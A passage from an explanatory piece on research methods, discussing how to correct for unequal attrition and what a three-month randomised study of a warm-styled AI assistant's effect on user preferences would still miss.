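One remedy is to apply the method separately to people who picked mostly warm answers on their first day and those who picked mostly plain ones. Departures would still have to run in one direction within each group, but the direction could differ between the groups. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) describes how using background characteristics in this way can also narrow the range.

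Another approach uses the first-day answers of people who later left. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes*, estimate how the whole distribution of answers changed among people who stayed, then apply that change to those who left. The method allows for a model that drives some people away and keeps others who would have left. It assumes that the hidden traits behind people's answers keep the same distribution over time within each group, which could fail if people left because the warm model had changed their tastes. For a single yes-or-no choice, the method gives a range instead of one figure.

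Unequal attrition matters in experiments with AI. In one experiment in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), retention was 89.8% among people assigned to a conversation that challenged their belief and at least 97.7% in the comparison groups, so the researchers had to trim 8% to 10% of the comparison groups' answers.

Dropout rates differed more between groups in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI. On one task the researchers trimmed 29% of the control group, which turned an estimated gain of 0.77 points into a range from −1.58 to 1.90. On another they trimmed 24%, but the estimated loss was larger, at 4.96 points, and the whole range stayed below zero. A large effect can still be detectable despite heavy attrition, but a 2-point change in taste probably would not be.

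### What the study would still miss

Many new users will already have used other assistants. Akbulut and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of UK adults reported using AI every day. If using a rival's model had already led people to prefer warmth, three months with Y might add little to that preference, and the study would misclassify it as the users' own.

Three months may also be too short. Sigerson and colleagues report that effects in Pandora's advertising experiment could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Effects can also reverse. Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including one against clickbait, to rank posts for randomly chosen users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Experts at the workshop that led to the paper thought such reversals were rare, but noted that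 there is little systematic public evidence.

The estimate would be too small if effects spread between people, for example through warm AI-written messages to colleagues in the X-only group. To limit this, the developer could assign whole workplaces to the same model, but would then need many more participants because colleagues tend to resemble each other.

Finally, the study covers only new sign-ups who agree to take part. It leaves out people who never join, perhaps because they dislike the assistant's style, and long-standing users, who may supply most of the feedback that developers train on. Long-standing users may also respond differently to another three months of warmth after years with earlier versions. The developer could run a parallel experiment on them, but could not randomise their earlier years of use.
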